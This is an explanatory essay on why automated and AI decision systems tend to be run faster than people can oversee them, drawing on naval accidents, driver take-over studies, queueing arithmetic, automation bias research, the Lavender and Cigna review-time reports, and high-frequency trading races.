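# The pressure to run automated systems faster than people can oversee them

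## What a decision loop is and where a person fits in it

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person can check what the system is doing and can correct or stop it before harm follows. Banks, armed forces and software companies offer it as a safeguard for machines that make decisions, including those that use artificial intelligence (AI). Oversight takes time because someone has to notice what the machine is about to do, judge whether it is right and intervene if it isn't. Many machines act well before a person can do all this. Critics of automation have warned about this mismatch since at least 1960. A stronger claim is that the people who design and buy such systems tend to make them run too fast for anyone to supervise.

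The US Navy has given that claim some official support. On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly to port near the Strait of Malacca and struck an oil tanker, killing ten sailors. The Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), which covered four accidents in the Western Pacific that year, noted a "tendency of designers to add automation based on economic benefits", such as smaller crews and fewer separate controls, "without considering the effect to operators" who learned their trade on older equipment. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding quotes the remark in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, but replaces "based on economic benefits" with an ellipsis.

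The remark is about automation and the skills of crews, not speed. Nobody has suggested that the McCain's steering system ran too fast for the sailors at the controls, who were confused about which console controlled which propeller. The Navy's finding therefore supports the charge that designers neglect the people who will have to supervise their machines, but the claim about speed remains unproven.

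### Boyd's cycle and the lesson of tempo

A decision loop is the repeated cycle in which a system senses its surroundings, interprets what it senses, decides and acts. The best-known version comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. Boyd named the steps observation, orientation, decision and action in briefing slides that Air University Press later published as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), so his version is commonly called the "OODA loop".

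*MCDP 6 Command and Control*, a 1996 US Marine Corps doctrine manual, explains each step. To observe is to take in information about one's own side, the surroundings and the enemy. To orient is to turn that information into a single mental picture, using estimates, assumptions and judgements. A decision follows, then an action, which changes the situation, so the cycle has to begin again.

Boyd's interest in speed came from air combat. A pilot whose aircraft could switch manoeuvres faster than the opponent's could keep the opponent responding to moves that were already over. Boyd generalised this into the advice to "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better, to get inside their loop. This confuses the slower side, because their picture of events is out of date by the time they form it.

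Boyd's followers took tempo to be the main lesson. In the Marine Corps version, whoever completes the cycle faster gains an advantage that grows with every pass, so even a small edge can decide the outcome if used repeatedly. The manual adds that only speed relative to the enemy counts, and that a commander should still be willing to wait when the situation calls for patience. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's briefings, likewise describes Boyd's idea of rapidity as including knowing when to slow down. These conditions are less well known than the emphasis on speed. An article from INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research, criticized the habit of reducing Boyd to the conclusion that "the shorter OODA loop always wins".

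Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that this reading misses the centre of the theory, which is orientation. Boyd held that experience, culture and inheritance shape how people orient themselves, and that orientation governs what they notice and how they decide. Johnson also reports that critics find the loop too abstract, of little use outside aerial combat, and hard to test. He replies that Boyd meant it as an analogy. That seems a fair defence of the loop as a description of what happens between seeing and acting, but it means the loop can't be taken as having shown that the faster side wins. The argument for tempo also applies only where there is an opponent, so it doesn't extend to controlling a ship's throttle.

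Orientation is the most important step for oversight because it is where operator judgement happens, meaning a person's informed assessment of whether an action is right, as opposed to merely approving it. Engineers can cut the time a machine takes to sense and act to milliseconds, but the supervisor still needs about as much time as before to understand the case. Johnson also argues that machines cannot reliably do the orienting themselves. Unlike the point about human time, that claim depends on what machines can do in a given year.

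### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a supervisor's position by its relation to the loop. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked for more than 35 years on air defence systems such as Patriot, which fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives definitions that also apply in civilian life. A customer of a hypothetical bank sends £20,000 to a solicitor as the deposit on a house, and the bank's fraud software scores the payment as suspicious.

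A person is in the loop if the system does not act until that person approves. Here the software holds the payment and passes it to an analyst, who releases or refuses it. If the analyst is away, the payment waits, and the customer may lose the house. The hold is itself an automatic action, strictly speaking, but the analyst can still undo it.

A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself unless that person stops it. Hawley also calls this supervisory control. The software now sends the analyst an alert and blocks the payment ten minutes later. If the analyst is at lunch, the block goes ahead. Those ten minutes are the review window, the time between a system's recommendation and the last moment a person can change the outcome.

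A person is out of the loop if nobody can intervene before the action takes effect. Hawley calls this autonomy. For example, the software blocks the payment immediately and irrevocably. The analyst can read about it the next morning and call the customer to apologise, but by then the seller has accepted another offer.

Changing a setting may be enough to move a person from one position to another. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley places such arrangements on a continuum, which fits cases where the review window is very short. For example, an analyst with two seconds to cancel a block is on the loop by definition but effectively out of it.

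In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the whole vocabulary of loops. They point out that a control loop in robotics is a real path that carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to motors, whereas being "kept in the loop" by a colleague only means receiving information. A bank could send its analyst a daily list of blocked payments and advertise a human in the loop, even though the analyst controlled nothing. Wilson and colleagues would rather ask who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect. Their complaint is sound, but the three terms remain usable if each is defined by what happens when the person does nothing and whether the person could have done otherwise.

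Even people who have plenty of time to review a decision may judge it badly. They may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. They may also lack the skill to judge well, because automation leaves people the hardest cases and takes away their practice, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation.

### Operating speed and fielding speed

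"Too fast to supervise" can refer to a system's operating speed, which is how fast it decides and acts once it is running, or its fielding speed, which is how fast it moves from development into real use. An increase in either can defeat oversight even if the other doesn't change, as the bank example shows.

Suppose the analyst is on the loop, with the ten-minute window, and needs five minutes to examine a payment properly. One analyst can examine 12 payments an hour. If the software flags 12 an hour at even intervals, the analyst sees them all. If the bank expands and the same software, which everyone understands well after years of use, flags 120 an hour, the analyst still examines 12 and the other 108 blocks, nine in ten, take effect without anyone having looked. The cause is the number of flagged payments, not how quickly the bank fielded the software. Putting the analyst back in the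 loop would stop the unexamined blocks, but it would also create a queue that grows by 108 customers an hour and a strong temptation to approve without reading.

In the opposite case, the software still flags 12 payments an hour, but the bank starts installing a new version every week after two days of trials. The analyst has the full five minutes for each payment but no longer knows what the software tends to get wrong. One version might treat house deposits as fraud because its developers tested it on few of them. Complaints take six weeks to arrive, and by then the bank has replaced that version several times. More time per payment would not help much because the analyst lacks experience with the system, just as slower releases would not have helped the analyst facing 120 alerts an hour.

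The McCain belongs with the second case. According to the Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents*, the ship had recently received a new bridge and navigation system with touch-screen controls. Only three months before installation began, the Navy sent the ship an assessment of training needs that left out the enlisted sailors who stand watch at the helm and left much to the crew's judgement. Submarine crews facing a similar refit get a list of the qualifications that the new equipment cancels and a plan for earning them again. Eight of the first 12 ships to receive an integrated bridge system of this family immediately reported losing throttle control during quick changes of speed, and the Navy needed nine months to fix the fault across the fleet. The reviewers concluded that if proper testing of such controls seems too expensive or too slow, the Navy should not modernise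 them.

Calendar time is a poor measure of fielding speed, though. Ding notes that the Navy had announced the contract for the McCain's system in 2008, nine years before the collision, but crews had no early say in the design. When the Navy surveyed them after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Ding contrasts this with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when a US Air Force software team repaired an overloaded flight-planning tool within 12 hours, with users' comments reaching the programmers as they worked. That was a single mission, as Ding concedes, and a planning tool is very different from a weapon. Still, it suggests that a release is too fast when operators can't learn and report back in time to keep up with it, and that some quick releases do let them keep up.

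### Wiener's warning

The general argument about speed is older than any of these systems. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960. He was answering the common reassurance that people can always step in and change what machines do because people build them.

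Wiener granted that people can in principle understand any machine they make, but nothing guarantees that they will understand it in less time than the machine needs to finish its task. Even correct criticism is useless if it comes after the task is over. This can happen with a machine that is no cleverer than its makers, as long as it is quicker within some limited range. Wiener wrote that, simply because people are slow, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified", much as a driver may see a wall too late to stop.

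Human action depends on feedback, so a supervisor needs timely information as well as an off switch. Wiener compared the loss of feedback to ataxia, a disorder in which patients may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they no longer sense their body's position. A supervisor who has a working switch but no timely information is in the same condition: "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." Machines that learn make this worse. Wiener cited draughts programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, by which time the programmers no longer followed many of the steps behind a move.

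Wiener concluded from this that when a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to interrupt it, they must make certain beforehand that the goal they have given it is the one they actually want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". The less people can do during operation, the more they must settle before the machine enters service. A bank that intends to block payments irrevocably therefore has the strongest reason to test its software slowly. Wiener saw the temptation to rush instead, and ended by rejecting the "naive assumption" that it is always better to put new powers into use quickly.

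Wiener's article supports its argument with examples but no measurements, and its conclusion is conditional. If the bank can reverse a block the next day with little loss, a slow analyst does no great harm. A machine's speed also matters only relative to how quickly people learn the results. In Wiener's example of a bottle factory, the owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production, even though no fast machine is involved. Within these limits, the reasoning holds for a fraud filter as well as a missile battery.

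### Designers or their incentives

Wiener explained how a machine can act too fast for its supervisors, but said little about why anyone would build one. The phrase about a naive assumption suggests that a habit of mind is partly responsible. Ding likewise traces the flaws in the bridge of the USS John S. McCain to the "proclivity of system designers" to automate and digitise without enough attention to operators.

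Ding's quotation omits the words "based on economic benefits", which point to a different reason for adding automation. Designers who add it for that reason are responding to a budget, in this case that of their customer, the Navy. The Navy's own reviewers record that between 2003 and 2005 it sought money to develop a destroyer bridge for three people, expecting to recover the cost through smaller crews. They also describe programme managers under pressure to cut costs. Ding's wider account is compatible with this, since it includes contractors who protect lucrative contracts and procurement officials who keep to familiar methods.

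The tendency to run automated systems faster than people can oversee them could be a disposition of technologists or a response to incentives that would move anyone in their place. A disposition should appear even where speed brings no reward, and should weaken when people with different training design the systems. A response to incentives should rise and fall with the rewards, and should also appear among admirals, investors and bank managers who have never written code. It matters which explanation is right because they call for different remedies. Replacing or re-educating the designers achieves little if their successors face the same budget and rivals.

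## How long human review takes and how it fails when time is short

How much speeding up a system weakens oversight depends on how long a supervisor needs to understand a case well enough to overrule the machine. Much of the best evidence comes from studies of drivers. Researchers have timed thousands of people taking back control of self-driving cars, because carmakers want to know how much warning to give someone who has been reading a magazine.

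Many of these researchers use a definition of situation awareness that the engineer Mica Endsley proposed in 1988. A person with situation awareness perceives what is nearby, comprehends what it means and projects what will happen next. The bank's fraud analyst, for example, perceives a £20,000 payment to an unfamiliar account, comprehends that it is the deposit on a house, and projects that the customer will lose the house if the bank blocks the payment. Each step depends on the one before, so an analyst who runs out of time after perceiving the payment has no basis for judging it.

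### How long drivers take

Take-over time runs from the warning (or the hazard, if there is no warning) until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean take-over time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers with a phone or other device in their hands took 1.33 seconds longer. Drivers who had already taken over once in the same experiment were about a second quicker.

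Drivers also took over more slowly when they had more time, averaging 3.95 seconds when there was little danger and 2.25 seconds in urgent situations. Zhang and colleagues infer that take-over time reflects motivation as well as ability, because people with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they act. The average of 2.72 seconds therefore measures how quickly drivers act, and they may need much longer to act safely. In several of the studies, hurried drivers responded quickly but braked or swerved hard.

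Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show* describes an experiment in which individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The averages also leave out people who never react. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and data from the road are rather different. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs reported by four manufacturers. Real danger may make people quicker, but these drivers may also have been professionals who were already watching the road.

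Drivers take longer to understand the traffic than to grab the wheel. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road from memory and marked which were faster or slower than their own. Their accuracy in placing the cars improved with viewing time up to about 7–12 seconds, then levelled off. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the length of the longest clip. To predict where a car will be in five seconds, a driver has to know its speed.

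Lu and colleagues also summarise earlier simulator studies. One of these, *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, gave drivers between 4 and 12 seconds before a hidden hazard appeared. Together with the meta-analysis, these results give a rough timetable.

| What the driver has achieved | Seconds needed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up from another task | 0.5 | Lu and colleagues |
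| Puts hands on the wheel | 1.5 | Lu and colleagues |
| Steers or brakes | 2.7 on average | Zhang and colleagues |
| Knows where the surrounding cars are | 7–12 | Lu and colleagues |
| Spots a hidden pedestrian hazard as well as someone who was driving all along | At least 8 | Lu and colleagues |
| Judges the relative speeds of other cars | 20 or more | Lu and colleagues |
| Controls the car steadily again | Up to 20–40 | Lu and colleagues |

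Engineers call the warning period a time budget, and it serves as the driver's review window. Researchers recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues compared these budgets with the take-over times in the same studies and found that drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to make their first action, with a recommended buffer of another 6 seconds after it. A review window has to be long enough for the supervisor to decide on an intervention and for the intervention to work. Liang and colleagues add that a budget can be too long, because drivers may treat a very early warning as a false alarm.

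United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car along a motorway at low speed, give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond. If the driver does nothing, the car stops itself. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports a simulator study with usable data from 87 people, who watched films, played Tetris, read magazines or pretended to eat popcorn until an alarm sounded. On average they took over in about 3 to 5 seconds, well within the 10 seconds, but one magazine reader took 24.4 seconds.

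Some of the quick responses were poor. At the study's London site, only 12% of the people playing Tetris on a handheld phone put the phone away completely before driving, compared with about 90% of the magazine readers. Participants rarely checked their mirrors. An engineer who measured only how long drivers took to touch the wheel would have counted many of these take-overs as successes.

### What carries over to other decisions

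The order of events in driving studies applies to other kinds of review better than the timings do. In most kinds of review, a person can press a button before understanding the case, so a record of prompt responses is weak evidence of sound judgement. The timings are harder to apply elsewhere because a driver returns to a practised skill, can see the relevant facts through the windscreen and knows from the alarm that something needs attention. A reviewer who receives a machine's recommendation may have none of these advantages. The driving figures are therefore a doubtful basis for rules about other decisions, such as the five-second minimum before lethal strikes that ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes.

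Trained reviewers can make some judgements very quickly. Lu and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which radiologists who saw X-rays for a quarter of a second detected 70% of obvious cancers, compared with 98% when they had unlimited time. For subtle cancers, the figures were 30% and 74%. Detection fell most in the difficult cases, which most need a human reviewer. Even with unlimited time, the radiologists missed about a quarter of the subtle cancers, so extra time helps only up to a point.

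Written work is harder to check at a glance. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) discuss police forces that use general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots, to summarise intelligence and draft reports. They point out that these texts can mislead by leaving out evidence even if every sentence is true. An officer who wants to know what a summary of a witness statement omits has to read the statement, which uses up much of the time the summary was supposed to save. Relins and Birks give no timings, but their argument suggests that a realistic review of such work takes nearly as long as doing it.

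### When cases arrive faster than people can review them

A driver has one take-over to deal with, whereas most reviewers face a stream of cases. If λ cases arrive each hour, each review takes τ hours and n reviewers share the work, the load on them is

ρ = λτ/n

The review load, ρ, is the fraction of the reviewers' time that the work requires. If a bank's only fraud analyst receives 12 alerts an hour and spends five minutes on each, the load is 12 × (5/60) = 1. At 120 alerts an hour, it is 10. When ρ exceeds 1, the queue grows without limit, and the bank has to hire more analysts, flag fewer payments or accept shorter reviews.

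A reviewer can manage a load of 1 only if alerts arrive at perfectly even intervals, and real alerts come in bunches. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, cases reach a single reviewer at random and the length of each review varies randomly around τ. The average wait before a review starts is then τρ/(1 − ρ). At a load of 0.5, payments wait five minutes on average and take another five to review, which uses up the whole ten-minute window. At a load of 0.9, the average wait is 45 minutes. A reviewer with a short window therefore needs a lot of idle time, which can look like waste to whoever pays for it.

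Roboticists ask the same question from the other side: how many robots can one person run? Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, called this number the "fan-out" in 2003. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to set it right again. Then

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a delivery robot can run for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. While it runs, the operator can help nine others, so the fan-out is ten. If each robot needs three minutes of help, the fan-out drops to four.

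The formula follows from the load equation. N robots that each need IT minutes of help in every cycle of NT + IT minutes put a load of N × IT/(NT + IT) on one operator, and this reaches 1 when N equals NT/IT + 1. The formula therefore gives the number of robots that would keep an operator constantly busy if no two needed help at once. It leaves out the time an operator takes to notice a robot in trouble and remember what it was doing. When Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added such delays to a model of drone control in 2008, the number of drones one person could handle fell by up to 67%, mainly because of lost situation awareness.

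These limits can make reviews less accurate. In a hypothetical company, software makes 1,000 recommendations a day, and a team needs 30 minutes to review each one carefully. Reviewing them all would take 500 hours a day, or about 21 teams working round the clock (500 ÷ 24 = 20.8). The company has only four teams, which can work a total of 96 hours a day, so they have just under six minutes for each recommendation.

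Suppose 2% of the 1,000 daily recommendations are wrong, or 20 a day, and a team's chance of missing an error after t minutes is e^(−t/3). With 30 minutes a case, the teams miss almost none of the errors. With six minutes, they miss about 3 of the 20, and with 20 seconds, about 18. At 20 seconds a case, one team could check all 1,000 in less than six hours, and the company could truthfully say that a person had looked at every case even though most of the errors were missed.

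In this example, cutting reviews from 30 minutes to six does little harm, and nearly all the damage comes from the cut to 20 seconds. That result depends on the assumed curve. If each team needs five minutes to read the file before it can begin to find errors, the four teams miss about 16 of the 20 errors instead of 3. To learn how far it can safely shorten its reviews, an organisation would have to measure its own curve, for example by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many its reviewers catch at different speeds.

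### Why a reviewer with enough time may still not check

The calculation assumes that reviewers use the time they have. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on patrol missed signs of submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to find out. For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps and reported its rare double steps. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed about one double step in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

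Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. A person who reviews a fairly reliable machine is also watching for rare errors. In the invented example, only one recommendation in 50 is wrong. Software developers who supervise AI agents describe a related problem, approval fatigue, in which their attention declines after many requests for permission. Better software makes errors rarer and reviewing duller, so a reviewer may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

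Lisanne Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's work in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* to argue that people can't watch for rare faults for much more than half an hour. A designer may add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge also pointed out that engineers give a decision to a computer because it can weigh more factors, more quickly, than the operator can, and then ask the same operator to check the decision. The operator can't repeat the calculation in the time available and can only judge whether the result looks reasonable. More time doesn't fully solve this problem, because the reviewer may also lack the information or skill to check the result.

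Automation bias is a different failure. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system didn't alert them, from errors of commission, where they follow its wrong advice. It describes how Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tried the company's Autopilot in 2016 and reported missing motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Within weeks, a driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had had time to respond to several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, but investigators found that he had ignored them and had been watching a film.

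The British Post Office scandal, which Kahn and colleagues count as automation bias, is the clearest case of human review failing when nobody was short of time. Faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. Officials kept believing the software even though this meant believing that hundreds of sub-postmasters had turned to theft and fraud. Kahn and colleagues also quote a researcher who blames management rather than technology for the scandal. Both explanations can be true, because managers who have staked their reputations on a system have a motive to believe it.

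### AI advice under time pressure

ARI writes that automation bias is well documented and intensifies as decision time shrinks, but the experimental evidence is less clear-cut. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. In each round they had a time limit for half of the images. The researchers counted automation bias whenever an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice.

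This happened in about 7% of cases, and the time limit made the errors larger but not more frequent. The experts also relied on the AI significantly more under the time limit, although their own first estimates still had slightly more influence on their final answers. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Yet the advice improved accuracy overall and offset some of the harm that time pressure did when the experts worked alone. A hospital that can't give its pathologists more time might reasonably conclude that they are better off with the AI, though a study of 28 people doing one task is weak evidence for setting policy.

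Earlier results conflict as well. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which time pressure made people rely more on automation and another in which it made them rely on it less. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians a limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians made more correct decisions when a display summarised the patient's data and recommended a treatment than when they had no AI support, even though some recommendations were wrong. They took no longer to decide.

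Two features of that experiment may explain the good result. The recommendation appeared only at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed a view, and some said they used it to check their own thinking. The participants were also experts in this kind of rushed decision. But every case had a time limit, so we can't tell from the experiment how much better the clinicians would have done with more time.

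The order in which people see the advice seems to matter more generally. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with non-experts. In one, people saw the AI's prediction first, and those short of time were less likely to adjust it enough when it was wrong. In the other, people made their own decision before seeing the advice, and those short of time tended to stick with it. People in a hurry apparently hold on to whatever they saw or thought first. That is a reason to let reviewers form a view before they see the machine's, although in a third experiment people under time pressure were faster, and about as accurate, when the AI's advice came first.

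Extra time helps only if people spend it on the evidence. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who had more to lose deliberated for longer but, if anything, deferred more often to wrong advice. The difference in how often they deferred wasn't statistically significant, so this is only a hint. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed an AI's predictions more often when explanations accompanied them, but much of the increase came from following wrong predictions, and their accuracy hardly changed. They took longest over the most persuasive explanations, so time alone would have been a misleading measure of how carefully they reviewed the predictions.

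### Twenty seconds and 1.2 seconds

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Abraham's sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man.

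The officers estimated that about 10% of the people marked were marked wrongly, while *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) gives a range of 10–20%. The check was too short and too narrow. Checking the target's sex could expose a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker or a man who shared a militant's name and nickname, and the officers mentioned both of these errors.

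The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify militants or to predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts of the review could be true, since the officers were describing what they did rather than what the directives require. But the 20-second figure comes from testimony, not from any record of review times.

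The evidence about the American health insurer Cigna is firmer because it comes from company records. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Cigna's software, PxDx, compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that the company accepted for that diagnosis. It passed the mismatches to a doctor, who could sign off the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 took about ten seconds.

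Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is a simple code-matching tool that involves no AI and helps pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said that the review takes place after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it. This is a fair answer to the charge that a machine was withholding treatment, and a doctor may well have thought carefully about the list when the company drew it up. But nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so a doctor who signed a refusal was at most endorsing the rule. Patients had their individual cases judged only if they appealed, and Cigna estimated in its own documents that 5% would.

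## Why competitors speed up even when both would be safer slower

An insurer can save money by shortening its reviews whether or not other insurers do the same. Competition gives it another reason, because an organisation that stops to check its machines may lose business to one that doesn't. Two rivals can both run their machines faster than either would like, even if both know that running them slower would be safer.

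### The race as a game

Suppose two rival banks each choose between having an analyst review suspicious payments before they go through (slow) and letting software decide at once (fast). Customers dislike waiting, so a bank that is fast while its rival is slow wins business. If both are fast, neither wins business from the other and both make more mistakes. The table shows the payoffs in arbitrary units, with bank A's first.

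| | B is slow | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is slow | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If bank B is slow, bank A gets 3 by staying slow and 4 by speeding up. If B is fast, A gets 1 by staying slow and 2 by speeding up. A therefore gets one more by speeding up, whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both speed up and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stayed slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither bank is reckless, and a promise to stay slow won't hold by itself, since each bank gains by breaking it.

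The outcome can change if a bank has to pay for its own mistakes. Suppose customers can claim compensation from a bank that speeds up alone, which cuts its payoff from 4 to 2.5. If both banks are slow, neither now wants to speed up alone, because its payoff would fall from 3 to 2.5. But if both are fast, neither wants to slow down alone, because its payoff would fall from 2 to 1. Either situation is stable once the banks are in it. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

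Each bank's choice then depends on how much it trusts the other to stay slow. If A believes that B will stay slow with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p) from staying slow and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) from speeding up. Staying slow has the higher expected payoff when p is greater than 2/3.

If banks had to compensate the victims of their mistakes in full, neither would need to trust the other to stay slow. If mistakes cost a fast bank 1.5 even when its rival is also fast, each earns only 0.5 when both are fast, less than the 1 a slow bank earns against a fast rival. Both banks then do best by staying slow. When the victims are outsiders who can't claim compensation, such as civilians in a war, the players are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

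Rivals who meet repeatedly have another way to stay slow. In the original game, a bank that breaks a promise to stay slow gains one unit today, but if its rival responds by being fast from then on, it loses one unit in every later round. Breaking the promise therefore brings no net gain if the bank values each round at least half as much as the one before. This works only if each side can see how fast the other is going. Banks can do this by timing each other's payments, but an army can't easily tell whether a person on the enemy's side is approving targets.

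### Races won by microseconds

Economists have measured a race of this kind in high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. Some firms are market makers, which constantly quote prices for buying and selling and earn the small difference between them. When news changes what a share is worth, other firms can profit from a market maker's old quote, so they rush to accept it before the market maker can cancel it. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping.

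In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied futures on the S&P 500 share index, which trade in Chicago, and a fund that tracks the same index, which trades in New York. When one price moves, the other has to follow, and until it does, a quick trader can profit by buying in one place and selling in the other. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit on each unit traded stayed at about 0.08 index points. Competition usually drives such profits down, but *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) explains that in this case it only raised the speed a firm needed to capture them.

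Budish and his co-authors blame the exchange's rule of processing orders one at a time as they arrive. Even if every firm sees the same news at the same instant and owns the same equipment, one order has to come first, and its sender collects the profit. Firms therefore keep paying to be slightly faster than each other.

Most market data leave out failed orders, so researchers could not see who had raced and lost. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this problem with 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel in the same share at the same price at almost the same moment, and only some succeeded.

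The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common gap between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, but random delays in the exchange's computers put it ahead. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume.

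The average race was worth only about £2, and one in five lost money. Together, the races added about 0.5 basis points to the cost of trading, or £5 on a £100,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%. They estimate that latency arbitrage is worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3–8.4 billion depending on how close together two orders must be to count as a race. The worldwide figure is the weakest of these estimates because they extrapolated it from nine weeks of data in one country.

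More recent data are harder to interpret. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines Chicago futures trades made within a few microseconds of each other and treats races as the leading explanation. But the public data omit failed orders, so the exchange's own handling of orders could also explain the timing.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the speed race as a prisoner's dilemma in which every firm pays for speed to avoid being sniped, and investors bear the cost. The London data only partly fit this description, because six firms won 82% of the races and, on balance, took money from everyone else. A firm that usually wins may well prefer the race to a slower market, and Aquilina and colleagues point out that the winners have good reason to defend the present rules. The data are strong evidence that firms race and that investors pay for it, but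 they don't establish that the fastest firms would gain if everybody slowed down.

People had stopped approving individual trades before these races, when computers replaced trading floors. Investors benefited from that change because trading became much cheaper, mostly in the 1990s and early 2000s. A window of 97 milliseconds was already far too short for a person to approve a trade. Shortening it to 7 milliseconds cost a great deal of money but did not further reduce human supervision of individual trades.

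### Replacing the race with an auction

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions as a remedy. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them together at a single price. A firm that is a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals gains from its speed only if news breaks in the last tenth of a millisecond of the interval, which is 0.1% of the time.

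Within an interval, firms have to compete on price. Suppose a market maker is offering shares at £10.00 when news makes them worth £10.05. Under the present rules, the fastest firm buys them at £10.00 and keeps the 5p. In an auction, several firms can bid for the same shares, pushing the price up towards £10.05. The market maker then loses little or nothing, so it no longer has to protect itself by quoting worse prices to everyone.

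The exchange changes the payoffs for every firm at once, so no firm has to trust its rivals. Some proposals to pace AI development rely on the same reasoning. But the auction removes only the reward for being faster. A tenth of a second is still too short for a person to check a trade, so human review of individual trades would require a much longer interval.

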